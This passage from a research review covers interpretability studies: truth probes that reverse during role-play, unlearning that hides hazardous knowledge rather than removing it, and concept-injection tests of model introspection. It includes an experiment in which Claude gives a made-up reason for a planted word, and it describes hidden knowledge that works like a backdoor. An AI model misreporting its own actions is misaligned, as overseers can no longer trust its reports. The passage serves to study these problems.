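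Truth readings can also reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's answers to yes-or-no questions about science and about the model itself. When the prompt said that it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, their first probe scored the wrong answers as factual, apparently because it had learned which answer was expected. To correct this, they added opposite-day examples to the training data.

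The improved probe still reversed in longer role-play. In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored wrong answers to questions about the conversation's topic as more factual than right ones, while its readings for unrelated science questions hardly changed. The reversal occurred even though other models or people had written the conversations and Gemma only processed them. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. When two characters in a script argued over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which character was speaking.

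This seems to contradict the finding that role-play barely changes the representation of truth. The results may differ because Lampinen and colleagues used conversations containing assertions about the topic of the test questions, whereas the system prompt for Darwin describes him but contains no arguments for the aether. Slocum and colleagues used system prompts that did contain arguments for a particular fact, and their standard probes usually reversed too. A truth probe's output may therefore depend partly on what the current context has established, and not only on the model's lasting beliefs. Nobody has tested this directly, but a simple experiment would be to have the model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns and then measure its representation of the statement again.

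The same explanation would account for prompted facts, which pass a probe but do not hold up when an opponent adds contrary evidence to the conversation. It also suggests that belief depth is better measured by taking the probe reading in several contexts, including some that challenge the claim and some that never mention it. If document training has changed what the model treats as true in general, the reading should stay high in all of them.

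### Knowledge that a model no longer shows

A model can also stop stating something it still stores. Developers use unlearning methods to make a model lose hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and usually judge success by whether its score on relevant questions falls. But a lower score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped stating it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in open models before and after unlearning. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They liken the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden response that only certain inputs trigger.

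Hidden knowledge is a practical concern because someone who gets around the block could recover it. Some developers use synthetic documents to replace dangerous facts with plausible falsehoods. A model trained this way could pass every test of belief in the falsehood and still have the original fact in its weights, so an evaluator has to test for both. Developers can also control where a model stores dangerous knowledge during training. Anthropic has published one method that confines it to a subset of the model's parameters, which developers can then delete, and another that puts it in modules they can switch on or off.

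## Models' reports about their own internal states

An experimenter who trains a model on false documents can't be sure what internal state the training produced. A model's claims about its own activations are easier to check, because the experimenter can insert a known state directly and see whether the model reports it.

Such a check is necessary because a model can fluently report a state it does not have. Both adders could print "I carried a 1" after answering 27 + 45, but the statement would be true only of the rule system. Language models train on many texts in which people describe their thoughts, so they can describe thoughts convincingly whether or not they have them. Even a true statement may not depend on the state it describes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer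 because training taught it to, without examining its own architecture.

Introspection is awareness of one's own thought processes. Its nature is disputed even in people. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some philosophers and psychologists consider it closely related to consciousness, while others call it an elaborate illusion.

### Concept injection

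Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, combined steering with a question about the steering. The method, called concept injection, works like this:

1. Record the model's activation just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for 100 other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
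3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Add the vector from just before this question until the end of the answer.
4. Ask the same question without adding anything. If the model claims to detect a thought, this is a false alarm.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the injected concept and didn't mention the concept before claiming to detect it. The order matters because a model that has already written about bread for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own words, as any reader could.

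Lindsey tested nine released Claude models on 50 words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model. In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", but the experiment can't show whether that description reflects anything in the activations.

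### Explanations that don't require introspection

A year of further experiments has weakened the case for introspection. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the apparent introspection could be explained in other ways. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of it, though a definite answer is not yet possible.

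The simplest alternative explanation is that the vector makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. But a model may assign a much higher probability to "no" when asked about breathing underwater than when asked whether someone has altered its activations, so the same shift towards "yes" could change only its answer about the activations.

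*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured the scores for "yes" and "no" directly, which can reveal a shift even when the answer stays the same. In small open models, a general shift towards "yes", regardless of the injected concept, explained the whole detection effect.

In the larger Gemma 3 27B, a single direction explains only part of the effect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided 500 concepts into those the model often detected and those it seldom detected, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the direction. Swapping the component along this direction between the groups lowered the detection rate for the often-detected concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except that component lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts matter. If detection depended only on this direction, the first swap would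 have reversed the two groups' detection rates.

Macar and colleagues also steered with the difference between two concept vectors and then with its opposite. Both directions triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, because a vector and its opposite can't both point towards "yes".

A vector for "bread" might also make the model more likely to write about bread, and it could do so by claiming to detect a thought about bread. To test this, Lindsey added an instruction to talk about any concept if the model detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still had a detection rate of 18% in 50 trials. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, and their models still detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms.

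Adding a "Paris" vector can make a model write "Paris" without any reflection on its activations, so naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than noticing the injection. *IFT* uses the term "causal bypassing", from Morris and Plunkett (2025), for cases where an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without acting through the internal state being reported.

A model can also detect an injected vector without identifying a related concept. When Lindsey injected concept vectors with their signs reversed, Opus 4.1 detected them about as well as ordinary ones, at a suitable strength. Random vectors had to be much longer to be detected, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The words it produced in these trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no apparent pattern.

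*Introspection or entropy?* proposes that entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write next, could instead explain the results in open models. An injection that made a model less certain in general could also make the model less likely to give its default answer of "no". Lindsey's 20 unrelated questions only partly rule this out.

### Noticing that something is odd

A model could also notice that something is unusual without recognizing that the cause is in its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding trials that manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

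Lindsey's basic result held for Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, with few false alarms and a reasonable detection rate. But when the models could answer only "injection" or "no intervention", they also labelled manipulated prompts as injections. This is weak evidence against introspection, because neither answer describes a manipulated prompt well.

The researchers then added a third option, textual manipulation. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often. Gemma mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had almost never reported an injection in the two-option test, also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. These results are harder to reconcile with a specific ability to monitor activations. However, the models were sensitive to the prompts' wording and the order of the options, so some failures may reflect difficulty with the format.

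Claude may do better, since Lindsey found that it can keep injected concepts separate from text. Lindsey injected a word's vector while the model processed an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All nine models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But Lindsey told the models which kind of information to report, so the experiment didn't test whether they could work out where an anomaly came from.

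Macar and colleagues traced part of the detection mechanism in Gemma. Some components, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Others, in layers soon after the injection, respond to unusual activations and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early components, but these suppress the same gates. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers identify the concept.

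This circuit is more complex than a push towards "yes", and Lindsey had suggested that the mechanism might be anomaly detection. Whether it counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues require a second-order process, which takes a representation of one of the model's own computations as its input. They compare injection detection to judging whether a review is positive. A model also uses its activations to do that, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. They accept that the Gemma circuit is an important step, but argue that it could be detecting anomalies in the same first-order way.

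### Reports that the text can explain

The text-only floor used for probes is also useful for checking models' reports. In a 2025 study, Li Ji-An and colleagues gave language models sentences labelled according to the models' own activations, then asked them to label new sentences. The researchers interpreted success as evidence that the models could monitor these activations. But many of the sentences described morally good or bad behaviour, so a model could also succeed by learning which kind of behaviour went with each label.

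Singh and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They trained a probe on randomly shuffled moral labels, so that its direction no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and used it to label the examples. The models' accuracy fell to nearly what they would get by always giving the most common answer. For labels based instead on the main directions of variation in the activations, classifiers given only the initial word vectors did about as well as the models.

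They found a similar problem in work by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Given three categories for the strength of the remembered fact, Gemma chose the correct one 48% of the time. A classifier given only the initial vectors for the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

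The models' failure on shuffled labels is limited evidence that they can't introspect, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples. But the text-only classifiers succeeded, so the original results can be explained without introspection.

### Trained denials

A model may also answer "no" because its developers trained it to deny having thoughts. Shiller's review examines how such denials relate to accurate answers. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of weakening the denials by removing from Gemma the direction associated with refusing requests, then repeating the injections. The table compares the results with those from the ordinary chat model and the base model, which was trained only to predict text.

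| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Detected injections | False alarms | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 40% | 42.3% | – |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Chat model without refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

The base model claimed to detect a thought about equally often with and without an injection, so its answers could not be used to tell whether there had been one. Removing the refusal direction from the chat model made it report many more injections, but it may have become either better at detecting them or more willing to say yes.

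Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. If *H* is the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the model without the refusal direction, *d*′ is 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity but a stricter standard for saying yes could detect 10.8% of injections with a false alarm rate of only about 0.1%. This is very close to the chat model's results. The large increase in detection is therefore compatible with a change in willingness to report, with no change in sensitivity. The calculation assumes that the internal signal varies normally and equally in both kinds of trial, which may not hold across different concepts.

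If training makes a model less likely to report an internal state, a "no" is weak evidence that there is nothing to detect. Removing this effect also increased false alarms, so a "yes" isn't always reliable either.

Training seems to make models better at distinguishing the two kinds of trial, as well as more cautious. Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. False alarms were still common after the model trained on example responses. They fell to about zero, while detection was moderate, only after it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. No single subject area in the training data was necessary for the effect, so this training didn't need to mention introspection.

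*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Keeling, 2026) found that safety training made models attribute minds less often to animals and natural objects as well as to themselves, and that removing the refusal direction reversed this. A model's denial that it has mental states can therefore reflect a general trained attitude towards minds, and a claim to have them after the removal can reflect a change in that attitude.

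### What a correct report establishes

If a model reports a thought about bread when researchers inject the "bread" vector, but not otherwise, the injected state caused the report. To count the report as introspection, Lindsey also requires the model to represent that it has the thought before reporting it, but acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose instead that a model must learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. For example, a model that inferred a high temperature from its own erratic text would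 have no advantage over another reader.

A correct report doesn't establish a general ability to introspect. In another experiment, Lindsey placed an unrelated word in Claude's previous answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the word's vector into activations from before that answer, Claude more often answered that the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the answer didn't have a similar effect.

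Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, but its account of what had happened was false, because Lindsey had supplied the word. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1, while injecting at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect in this experiment. Lindsey infers that different mechanisms support the two abilities, and suggests that each may be a narrow circuit.

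A correct report also doesn't show that a model has experiences. Lindsey says the results could arguably support a form of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. The results don't directly address whether the model feels anything, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from them.

Injected concepts are also artificial, so success with them may not carry over to states that arise in ordinary use. Researchers could look for conversations in which Claude's "desperate" reading rises without signs of desperation in the text, then ask Claude about its state. If its answers matched the reading more closely than predictions from the text alone did, this would be evidence that Claude can report a naturally occurring state.

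Researchers outside Anthropic can't run this test on Claude because they have no access to its activations. Singh and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to check Lindsey's results, and their failures with open models don't show that Claude would fail too. Shiller accepts that only researchers inside the leading companies can directly test the most plausible candidates for introspection. But since other explanations account for similar behaviour in open models, Shiller argues that these researchers now need to show that their models are different.
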